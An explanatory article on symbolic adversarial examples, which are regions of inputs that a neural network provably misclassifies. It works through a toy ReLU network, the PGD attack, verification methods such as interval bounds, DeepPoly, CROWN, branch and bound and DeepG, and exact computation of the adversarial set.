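# Symbolic adversarial examples: describing whole families of inputs that fool a neural network

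## What is a symbolic adversarial example?

A symbolic adversarial example is a region of inputs, described by a formula, where a neural network provably gives the same wrong answer for every input. An ordinary adversarial attack produces a single input that fools the network, such as a slightly altered photograph of a cat that the network labels as a truck. The formula for a symbolic adversarial example might instead give a range for every pixel, such as "pixel 1 between 0.31 and 0.36, pixel 2 between 0 and 0.12", and it comes with a proof that the network mislabels every image within those ranges.

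The idea belongs to neural network verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about a network's behaviour on infinitely many inputs. *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Its method, later called PARADE, is the best-developed way of finding regions of adversarial inputs.

### A classifier small enough to draw

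A classifier takes an input, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. A neural network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU is therefore either off (it outputs zero) or on (it outputs its input), and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function of its input. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) work with ReLU networks but note that their method extends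 to other functions that straight lines can bound from above and below.

Real image networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs, which makes their failures impossible to picture. The following toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Let h1 be the score of a wrong class (the target) and h2 the score of the right class. The margin is the target's score minus the score of its strongest rival, and here there is only one rival, so the margin is

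g = h1 − h2.

Where g is positive the network answers wrongly. A tie, g = 0, counts as right. A few points, worked by hand:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | g | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | right |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | right |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right (tie) |

Take the first of these points, (0.5, 0.25), as the original input, and suppose that every point of the unit square counts as a changed version of it that ought to keep its label. The wrong answers then fill exactly the part of the square where x2 is above 1/2 and x1 + x2 is above 1. Here is the square on a ten-by-ten grid of test points, with # for a wrong answer and a dot for a right one:

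```
 x2
0.95   . # # # # # # # # #
0.85   . . # # # # # # # #
0.75   . . . # # # # # # #
0.65   . . . . # # # # # #
0.55   . . . . . # # # # #
0.45   . . . . . . . . . .
0.35   . . . . . . . . . .
0.25   . . . . . . . . . .
0.15   . . . . . . . . . .
0.05   . . . . . . . . . .
      0.05      →      0.95   x1
```

The shape has corners at (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and it covers 3/8 of the square. It is the toy network's adversarial set, which contains every adversarial input, whether or not an attack has found it.

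### What an attack finds

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, even if the network otherwise recognised objects well. It also reported that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. The intent matters because an attacker picks the most damaging change, while random noise of the same size may have no effect.

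A "small" change is defined by a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that should keep its label. For images, this set commonly contains every image x̄ that satisfies ‖x̄ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel differs from the original image x by more than ε. In the toy example, ε = 0.75 around (0.5, 0.25), cut off at the legal limits 0 and 1, gives the whole square, though no real benchmark allows changes that large. If the network classifies x correctly, an adversarial example is any x̄ in the perturbation set of x that the network assigns to another class.

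*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tests networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It uses ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. One ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, and 0% under attack.

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step as

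x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ).

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π moves the result back into the perturbation set if it is outside. After some number of steps, the attack returns one point.

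On the toy network, with the margin g in place of the loss and α = 0.2, a run from (0.9, 0.4) succeeds in one step. Both hidden units are on at that point. Raising x1 lifts both scores equally, while raising x2 lifts the wrong score and lowers the right one, so the step changes only x2 and lands on (0.9, 0.6), where g = 0.2. A run from the original input (0.5, 0.25) gets stuck. Its first step lands on (0.3, 0.45), where both units are off, the scores are tied and the gradient is zero. The attack can't move from there, even though three eighths of the square is adversarial. Attackers get around this by restarting from many random points.

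### What one point leaves out

Individual adversarial points are enough to show that a network is fragile. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists in the perturbation set. Nobody can search the whole set, so a stronger attack may always find adversarial examples that earlier attacks missed. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, an attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. When that bound is 0%, the true robust accuracy must also be 0%.

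The successful attack returned a single point, (0.9, 0.6), which doesn't show how far the failure extends. If x2 stays at 0.6, the network answers wrongly for any x1 above 0.4. If x1 stays at 0.9, lowering x2 from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough to restore the right answer. So near this point the failure hardly depends on x1 but depends a good deal on x2.

The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so if g is strictly positive at some point, it stays positive in a small neighbourhood of that point. Every adversarial example with a positive margin is therefore surrounded by others. But the neighbourhood could be tiny, and continuity alone gives no useful estimate of its size.

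The experiments suggest that the failures are extensive. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but their end points were about as far apart as random points of the perturbation set. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but was still considerably higher than at a random point. This hints that many of the inputs between the end points are also adversarial, although a high loss at the measured points doesn't prove that the loss is high at the unmeasured ones.

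Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. By one measure of effective dimension, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 for natural images of the class. This makes it unlikely that a network's mistakes are isolated points. However, they sampled from the entire space of images rather than a small ball around one photograph, so the result doesn't show how large the adversarial part of a perturbation set is.

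*Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) makes the case for regions with a picture of a handwritten 0. Around the 0 is the set of altered versions that should still be read as 0, and inside that set is a patch where the network fails. An attack finds two points in the patch. According to the paper, these points don't show that the whole patch is adversarial, so the network may later misbehave in ways nobody has seen. Finding points takes little compute, however, while computing the exact patch is infeasible for a realistic network. A symbolic adversarial example is a compromise that covers as much of the patch as one can describe and prove adversarial.

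### The definition

Two versions are in use, one for changes to pixel values and one for geometric changes such as rotation.

For pixel changes, start with an input x, a classifier f, a limit ε, and a target class t that differs from the correct answer f(x). A convex region R of the input space is a symbolic adversarial example around x if every point x̄ in R satisfies both

- ‖x̄ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so that x̄ is an allowed change of x, and
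- f(x̄) = t, so that the network assigns x̄ to the target class.

"Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of R stays inside R. The network must assign every point in R to the same wrong class, so a patch of altered 5s that it classifies partly as 3 and partly as 8 would need at least two regions. The conditions set no minimum size. Even a single adversarial image satisfies them, so how interesting a region is depends on how much it contains. A region with more than one point contains infinitely many, so testing points one by one can't establish the second condition. Establishing it requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about the network's output for every input in a region.

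For geometric changes, let T(x, p) be the image that results from transforming x with parameters p, such as a rotation angle, a scaling factor and a sideways shift. Each parameter has a permitted range. The region R is now a convex set of parameters within those ranges, with f(T(x, p)) = t for every p in R. An example is "all rotations between 4 and 7 degrees combined with all scalings between 90% and 95%", provided the network outputs t for every such combination. This region has two dimensions, whereas a region of MNIST images has 784, one for each pixel. The corresponding images form a curved sheet in pixel space, because pixel values don't change in proportion to the angle. The convexity requirement applies only to the parameters, not to this sheet.

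### Boxes and polytopes

The formula has to be simple enough for a verifier to handle, and it usually describes a box or a polytope. A box gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit: l1 ≤ x1 ≤ u1, l2 ≤ x2 ≤ u2, and so on. For an MNIST image, that takes 1,568 numbers, two for each of the 784 pixels. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, each of which may involve many coordinates. Every box is a polytope whose inequalities each involve only one coordinate.

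In the toy network, the box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0.6 to 1 lies entirely inside the adversarial set, because x2 is always at least 0.6 and x1 + x2 is always at least 1.1. Its area is 0.2, a little over half of the 3/8 available. It mostly misses the pointed corner at the upper left, where x1 can be small as long as x2 is large. A box can't describe this dependence because it bounds each input separately. A polytope can include the inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 1.01, which together with x2 ≥ 0.51 captures nearly the whole set.

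An advantage of boxes is that the width of each interval shows how much that input can vary. Dimitrov colours each pixel of an image by the number of values it can take within the box, which shows where the attack is sensitive to small changes and where the pixel values hardly matter. Polytopes contain more inputs, but they take longer to find and are hard to measure.

The box just described is an under-approximation of the adversarial set, meaning that it lies entirely inside the set. An over-approximation is a region that contains the whole set. For example, the upper half of the square, x2 ≥ 0.5, includes every adversarial point and also a triangle of points that the network classifies correctly. A symbolic adversarial example must be an under-approximation, because every point in it must fool the network. An over-approximation can instead be used to show that every point outside it is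 safe. Work on preimages uses the same two terms. A preimage is the set of all inputs that a network maps to a chosen set of outputs, so the adversarial set for one target class is the part of a preimage that lies in the perturbation set. Björklund and colleagues regard the under-approximation as the stronger guarantee because every input in it has the property in question.

### Two kinds of "robust", and a change of name

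Most verification research looks for the opposite kind of region, one where the network classifies every point correctly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a network robust at an input if the correct class outscores every other class at all points of the surrounding ball. *LEVIS* (2024) searches for the largest input regions that are free of adversarial examples. In the toy, the box with x1 from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.4 is one such region. The proof techniques are closely related, since only the class that has to win is different. But failing to be robust is a much weaker property than being adversarial throughout, because one misclassified point is enough to refute robustness, while a symbolic adversarial example requires a proof about all points. The full unit square, like most regions one might draw at random, is neither robust nor adversarial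 throughout.

A symbolic adversarial example also differs from an adversarial example that survives changes in practice. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) described a method, expectation over transformation, for making examples that stay adversarial over a whole distribution of conditions, such as viewpoints and lighting. Its best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that the mistake occurs in most cases when the viewing angle changes. Because the method samples transformations and optimises an average, the classifier may still recognise the turtle from some angles, whereas a symbolic adversarial example allows no exceptions within its region.

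The PARADE paper's change of title has made this vocabulary harder to follow. The first version, posted online on 23 July 2020 as *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples*, defined its regions as guaranteed to contain only adversarial examples, and reported regions holding about 10^258 of them. The third version, dated 17 March 2022, has a reworked algorithm and a new title, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR. Its abstract describes connected input regions guaranteed to be robust to changes in pixel intensity and to geometric transformations. "Robust" there describes the attack, which still fools the network when someone alters the image a little further. A "provably robust adversarial example" is therefore the same kind of object as a "symbolic adversarial example", but a "provably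 robust region" in the rest of the verification literature is usually the opposite, a region that contains no adversarial examples.

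## How can a verifier prove that a whole region is misclassified?

A verifier that checks robustness takes the correct class c and asks whether its score beats every other score at every input x̄ in the region R:

f_c(x̄) − f_y(x̄) > 0 for every class y other than c.

To prove R adversarial, one swaps in the target class t:

f_t(x̄) − f_y(x̄) > 0 for every class y other than t.

The rivals y now include the correct class. The query is otherwise the same as the one for robustness, so a program that can prove robustness can also prove a symbolic adversarial example. With ten classes, there are nine differences between the wrong class's score and its rivals' scores, and the smallest is the margin. The verifier has to show that the margin stays above zero throughout R.

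A verifier doesn't need the exact minimum of the margin to prove that a whole region is misclassified. If the margin never falls below 0.2, proving that it never falls below 0.03 is enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *PREMAP* that non-linear units make the verification problem NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Practical verifiers therefore start with a lower bound that is quick to compute, and do more computation only if that bound isn't positive.

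### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and upper bound for each unit separately, working forward from the input. We can apply it to the toy network from the previous section, on the box with x1 from 1/2 to 1 and x2 from 3/4 to 1. We write z1 and z2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs.

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 1/4 and 1. It is always positive, so the first unit is on and h1 = z1.
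- z2 = x1 − x2 lies between −1/2 and 1/4. The second unit may be on or off, and h2 lies between 0 and 1/4.
- The margin g = h1 − h2 is therefore at least 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

A bound of 0 doesn't prove that the whole box is misclassified, because a tie counts as a right answer. The true minimum over the box is 1/4, at the corner (1/2, 3/4). Interval arithmetic misses it because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2 without accounting for their shared dependence on x1. The lowest h1 requires x1 = 1/2 and the highest h2 requires x1 = 1, so no input produces both.

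### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how each unit depends on the input. Two closely related verifiers made this practical. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which PARADE uses.

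A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the region is already linear. The trouble comes from the unstable ones, whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Over that range the graph of the ReLU is a bent line, flat from l to 0 and then rising to the point (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

- h ≥ 0,
- h ≥ z,
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

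The last side is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Replacing the ReLU with these lines is called a linear relaxation. The relaxation allows every value of h that the network can produce, along with some that it can't.

In the toy example only the second unit is unstable, with l = −1/2 and u = 1/4. It counts against the target, so a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on h2, which is h2 ≤ (z2 + 1/2)/3. Substituting gives

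g ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1/2)/3 = (2/3)x1 + (4/3)x2 − 7/6.

Call the right-hand side L(x). It is a linear function of the input, and its minimum over a box takes no search. Where a coordinate has a positive coefficient, use its lower limit, and where the coefficient is negative, use the upper limit. As a formula, for L(x) = a1x1 + … + anxn + b on a box with limits li and ui,

min L = b + Σ max(ai, 0)·li + Σ min(ai, 0)·ui.

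Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at (1/2, 3/4) and equals 1/3 + 1 − 7/6 = 1/6. This is positive, so the network misclassifies every point in the box. The bound is lower than the true value of 1/4 because the upper line gives h2 as 1/12 at that corner, but its actual value is 0.

With more than two classes, the verifier computes one such L for each rival class. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* calls the smallest of their minima the certification error. Despite the name, a higher certification error is better, and a positive one proves that the region is adversarial.

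Some units count in the target's favour, and for these the verifier needs a lower line. The triangle has two, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If the verifier kept both, each such unit would double the number of possible bounds, so a sum over p of them would have 2^p. DeepPoly keeps only the line that leaves the smaller area between itself and the upper line, which is h ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and h ≥ z otherwise. For the unstable unit above, the areas are about 0.09 and 0.19, so DeepPoly would keep h ≥ 0. CROWN uses the same rule, except for ties. On the larger networks in the CROWN paper, this adaptive choice increased the certified distance by 19 to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always made the lower line parallel to the upper one.

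Every line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) adjusts α with gradient steps to tighten the bounds, a technique now known as α-CROWN. The optimisation can stop at any point, because a poor α gives a looser bound that is still valid. Dropping one side of the triangle also loses little. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the best choice of slopes gives the same bound as a linear programming solver that keeps all three sides, provided both start from the same l and u for every unit.

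### Back-substitution through many layers

In a deeper network, a unit's bounds depend on the units in the layer before it. The verifier starts from the margin and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It works backwards layer by layer until only input coordinates remain.

Singh and colleagues illustrate what this gains over plain intervals. Their small network has inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and a unit in its second layer adds ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). Each ReLU is at most 2, so intervals bound the sum by 4. The upper lines are 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. When these are added, x2 cancels and the bound becomes x1 + 2, which is at most 3. (The true maximum is 2.)

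The same cancellation is why a verifier should bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately. In that network, DeepPoly bounds one score between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. From these bounds alone, the first score could be lower than the second by as much as 1. But the second score is also a term in the first, so it cancels in the difference, and back-substitution proves that the first score is always higher by at least 1.

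To draw the lines for an unstable unit, the verifier first needs that unit's l and u. It computes them by treating the unit as the output and running the same procedure on the layers below. For a network with m layers of n units, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ steps. In 2018, it took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units, while the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours for one with 300 units and five inputs. CROWN's speed comes with looser bounds, and the looseness tends to build up with depth.

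### When the bound comes out negative

A larger box in the toy network, with both inputs between 0.55 and 1, is too much for one pass of linear relaxation:

| Box | Intervals | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 in [0.5, 1], x2 in [0.75, 1] | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x1 in [0.55, 1], x2 in [0.55, 1] | −0.35 | −0.125 | 0.1 |

On the second box, z2 ranges from −0.45 to 0.45, the upper line is 0.5·z2 + 0.225, and L(x) = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 1.225, which has its minimum at the corner (0.55, 0.55). A verifier can run the network at that corner and find a margin of 0.1, so the suspected exception is a false alarm. This check doesn't complete the proof, because L is also negative at nearby points.

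DeepPoly and CROWN are incomplete verifiers. A positive bound proves that the whole region is misclassified, but a negative bound is inconclusive, because the region might contain an input that the network gets right or the relaxation might be too loose. Even then, the margin is positive wherever L is positive. In this example, L is positive on the whole box except a small triangle at the lower-left corner, about 5% of the box's area. PARADE uses this information to decide how to shrink a box.

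The alternative is to keep the region and divide the problem. The loose part of the relaxation is the unstable second unit, which switches on the line x1 = x2, so cut the box there:

- Where x1 ≥ x2, the unit is on, and g = (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 − 1, which is at least 0.1.
- Where x1 ≤ x2, the unit is off, and g = x1 + x2 − 1, which is also at least 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the whole box is adversarial. Neither half needed any relaxation, which is why the proof recovers the true minimum.

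This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound on the whole region, splits the region if the bound isn't good enough, and repeats on the parts until it has proved all of them or found a real exception. It can split on units, as above, or on input coordinates. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common rules for splitting on coordinates. One halves the longest side of the box, and the other halves the side with the largest product of width and coefficient in L. On the toy box, the first rule takes three splits and seven bound computations, and the second takes two splits and five computations. Splitting on the unit takes one split and three computations, counting the failed first attempt.

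Splitting on unstable ReLUs makes a verifier complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the verifier no longer needs to approximate it. But k unstable ReLUs can produce 2^k cases, so even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical.

There is also a technical obstacle. A split such as x1 ≤ x2 cuts the box diagonally, and the closed formula for the minimum only works on boxes. Ignoring the split while minimising did no harm above, but it can. Take x1 from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from 0.55 to 1. On the part where x1 ≤ x2, the margin is x1 + x2 − 1, and minimising over the whole box gives 0.35, at a corner that violates the split. Older verifiers handed such problems to a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues, whose method is β-CROWN, add a multiple of the split constraint instead.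 Since x1 − x2 is never positive on this part, for any β ≥ 0,

x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 + β(x1 − x2).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2x1 − 1, and its minimum over the box is 0.6, the exact answer for this part. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, as it does for α. It can also detect combinations of splits that no input satisfies, because the bound then grows without limit as β increases. Without these multipliers, CROWN can't detect all such combinations, so splitting alone doesn't make it complete.

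Splitting can make a large practical difference. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Wang and colleagues proved 72.7% of 1,000 test images robust with splitting, compared with 15.8% for a single pass of CROWN or DeepPoly. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, splitting raised the proportion from 24.1% to 24.8%, the most any verifier could prove. These results are for robustness, and the gain for adversarial regions could be different, but they show that many "not proved" results can be due to the relaxation.

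The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. According to Li and colleagues, it typically runs PGD first to look for a counterexample, then tries bounds without splitting, and then turns to branch and bound. For a symbolic adversarial example, PGD instead searches the region for an input on which the target class does not get the highest score. If it finds one, the region is too big. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) attributes much of the tool's speed to evaluating thousands of sub-problems at once on graphics processors. If the time limit runs out, the answer is still "unknown", so in practice even a complete method often fails to reach a decision.

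The order in which a verifier visits the parts matters mainly when the region contains an exception, because otherwise it has to prove every part anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a method that first visits the parts most likely to contain an exception, judging by how negative a part's bound is and how many splits produced it. Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing approaches on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the clearest gains on queries that turned out to be false.

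A proof also covers only the network that the verifier analysed. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and rounding could erase a margin of 0.000001. DeepPoly's bounds account for rounding. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks CROWN-style certificates inside the proof assistant Lean, against a formal definition of the network, so nobody has to trust the verifier that produced them.

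### Rotations and scalings

The methods so far assume a box of pixel values, but a range of rotations traces a curve in pixel space. Each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of up to four original pixels, and the weights vary with the angle. Giving every pixel the full interval of values it takes over the range would again lose the constraint that all the pixels share one angle.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a method that bounds each pixel from above and below by linear functions of the transformation parameters. Its running example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees).

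1. DeepG samples some angles, in this case 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, and computes the pixel's value at each: 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that lies below these five values and as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. Between the samples, the pixel may dip below that line. DeepG bounds the worst dip by dividing the range of angles into pieces and using limits on how fast the pixel can change within each. It finds a violation of 0.08, to within a tolerance of 0.02.
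3. It lowers the line by both amounts. The final bound, 0.97 − 0.90φ, holds for every angle in the range.

The upper line is found in the same way. Sampling only suggests where to put the lines, and the second step makes them proven bounds.

The verifier can continue its back-substitution past the pixels to the rotation angle. DeepPoly supplies a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of pixel values. The verifier replaces each pixel with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each pixel with a negative coefficient by its upper line, which gives a lower bound that is linear in the angle. The closed formula then gives the minimum of this bound over the permitted range. A positive minimum proves that the network misclassifies every rotation in the range. With several parameters, the region is a box in those parameters and the calculation is the same.

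For ordinary robustness queries with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the MNIST images they tested, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, they certified 77.0%, compared with 0%. The relaxation still includes images that no rotation produces, because each pixel can vary between its two lines independently of the others, and these images can make a proof fail. Narrower parameter ranges bring the lines closer together, so DeepG splits the ranges and certifies the pieces separately. This is practical with three or four parameters. Halving each of four ranges makes 16 pieces, while halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would make 2^784.

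## Can every adversarial input be described exactly?

In principle, we can describe every adversarial input exactly if the network uses ReLUs. Branch and bound cut the second toy box along the line where a unit switches. If we make every such cut across the whole perturbation set, we get the complete adversarial set as a finite list of polytopes, but the list can get very long.

### One polytope for each activation pattern

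An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once we fix a pattern, the network is linear, so the input zj of each unit is a linear function of the network's input x. An input has this pattern exactly when zj(x) > 0 for every unit that is on and zj(x) ≤ 0 for every unit that is off. Requiring the target class t to score higher than every other class adds one linear inequality for each other class. A box-shaped perturbation set adds two per coordinate.

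With N ReLUs, K classes and n inputs, this gives N + (K − 1) + 2n linear inequalities, which together define a polytope. The polytope may be empty, and the strict inequalities exclude some of its faces. Every input has some pattern, so the polytopes for all the patterns together contain exactly the adversarial inputs for class t. If any wrong class counts as adversarial, each pattern can have up to K − 1 polytopes, one per wrong class.

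The toy network has two ReLUs and therefore four patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Margin g | Adversarial part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x2 − 1 | triangle (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (1, 1) | 1/8 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 | triangle (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1/4 |
| off | on | x2 − x1 | none, g is negative | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | none, the scores tie | 0 |

The areas add up to 3/8, as they should. The two triangles share an edge and together form a convex four-sided shape, so the single polytope x2 > 1/2, x1 + x2 > 1 would describe both. Going pattern by pattern gives a correct list, but not always the shortest one.

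### Following the pieces through the network

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, many of which no input produces. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) finds the ones that occur by passing a set of inputs, described as a union of polytopes, through the network one layer at a time. A layer's weights turn each polytope into another polytope, which the ReLUs split by the signs of its coordinates. The ReLUs leave the part with only positive coordinates unchanged, collapse the part with no positive coordinates to the origin, and flatten the mixed parts by setting their negative coordinates to zero. The result is again a union of polytopes, which becomes the input set of the next layer.

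The test network had random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven units. Its 49 ReLUs allow 2^49 on/off patterns, about 560 trillion. For inputs between −1 and 1, the method produced 1,250 polyhedra.

Geometry explains part of this gap. The seven units of the first layer switch along seven planes, and seven planes can cut three-dimensional space into at most 64 pieces, not 2^7 = 128. In the example there were 20 pieces after the first layer. In general, one layer of N units with n inputs creates at most

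C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

pieces, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. For a fixed n this grows like N^n, far more slowly than 2^N. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, however, the sum equals 2^N and the saving is gone. That is the usual situation for the narrow layers of an image network with hundreds of pixels.

Xiang and colleagues compute which outputs are possible, which shows whether the network can go wrong but not on which inputs. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, find those inputs by storing with each piece of the input set the linear function y = Mx + d that the network computes there. The condition for an unsafe output, a·y + c ≤ 0, then becomes a condition on the input, (aᵀM)x + (aᵀd + c) ≤ 0. The inputs in the piece that satisfy it are exactly the unsafe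 ones.

The face lattice in the title lists a polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and shows which contain which. To check whether a unit switches inside a piece, the method evaluates the unit's input at the piece's corners. If some values are positive and others negative, the unit cuts the piece, and the new corners lie on the edges whose ends have opposite signs. The steps for the toy network are as follows.

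1. The first unit's input, x1 + x2 − 1, is −1 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other two corners. It cuts the square along the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1).
2. The second unit's input, x1 − x2, is 1, 0 and −1 at the corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) of the upper triangle. The cut runs from (1, 1) to the middle of the opposite edge, (1/2, 1/2).
3. In the right-hand piece, the margin is −1 at (1, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1/2, 1/2). One more cut, through (1, 1/2), leaves the triangle of area 1/8. In the left-hand piece the margin isn't negative at any corner, so the whole triangle of area 1/4 stays.

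In the lower half of the square the margin isn't positive at any corner, so that half contributes nothing.

The largest networks in these experiments had thousands of ReLUs, but never more than a handful of inputs:

| Source | Inputs | ReLUs | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 3 | 49 | 1,250 | 1,238 s (705 s on four cores) |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | 500 | 4,339 | 8 s |
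| Yang and colleagues | 2 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 803 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 s |

For the two-input networks, Yang and colleagues first divided the input range into 1,024 parts to process them in parallel, which may inflate the number of pieces. That number depends on more than network size, since the network with 3,822 ReLUs has about half as many pieces as the one with 3,057.

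Yang and colleagues also tested ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Under one safety property, a network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option for any input in a given range, and 39 of the 45 networks violate it. For one of these, they computed the full set of violating inputs as a union of 104 polytopes, so every other input in the range satisfies the property. The range takes the place of the perturbation set around an original image.

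Checking this property took a reported 255 seconds for all 45 networks, but it reused pieces computed for another property, which had taken 31,312 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes per network. ReluVal, a verifier that only answers yes or no, settled that other property in 467 seconds. Computing every piece is therefore a slow way to answer one question, but it is useful if one has several questions about the same inputs or wants to see the failures themselves.

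Storing a set by its corners is also impractical in high dimensions. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but a box over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 2^784, so the method couldn't store even the initial box. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions and leave a more compact representation to future work.

### Working backwards from the wrong answer

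*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) starts instead from a set of outputs and computes its preimage layer by layer, from last to first. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and the set consists of all y with Cy ≤ d, then its preimage consists of all x with CWx ≤ d − Cb, even if W has no inverse. Going back through the ReLUs requires a separate case for each pattern of on and off units in the layer. In the toy network, the wrong outputs are those with h1 > h2. If both units are on, this condition becomes z1 > z2. If only the first is on, the condition always holds, and in the other two cases it never does. Writing z1 and z2 in terms of x1 and x2 gives the same two triangles.

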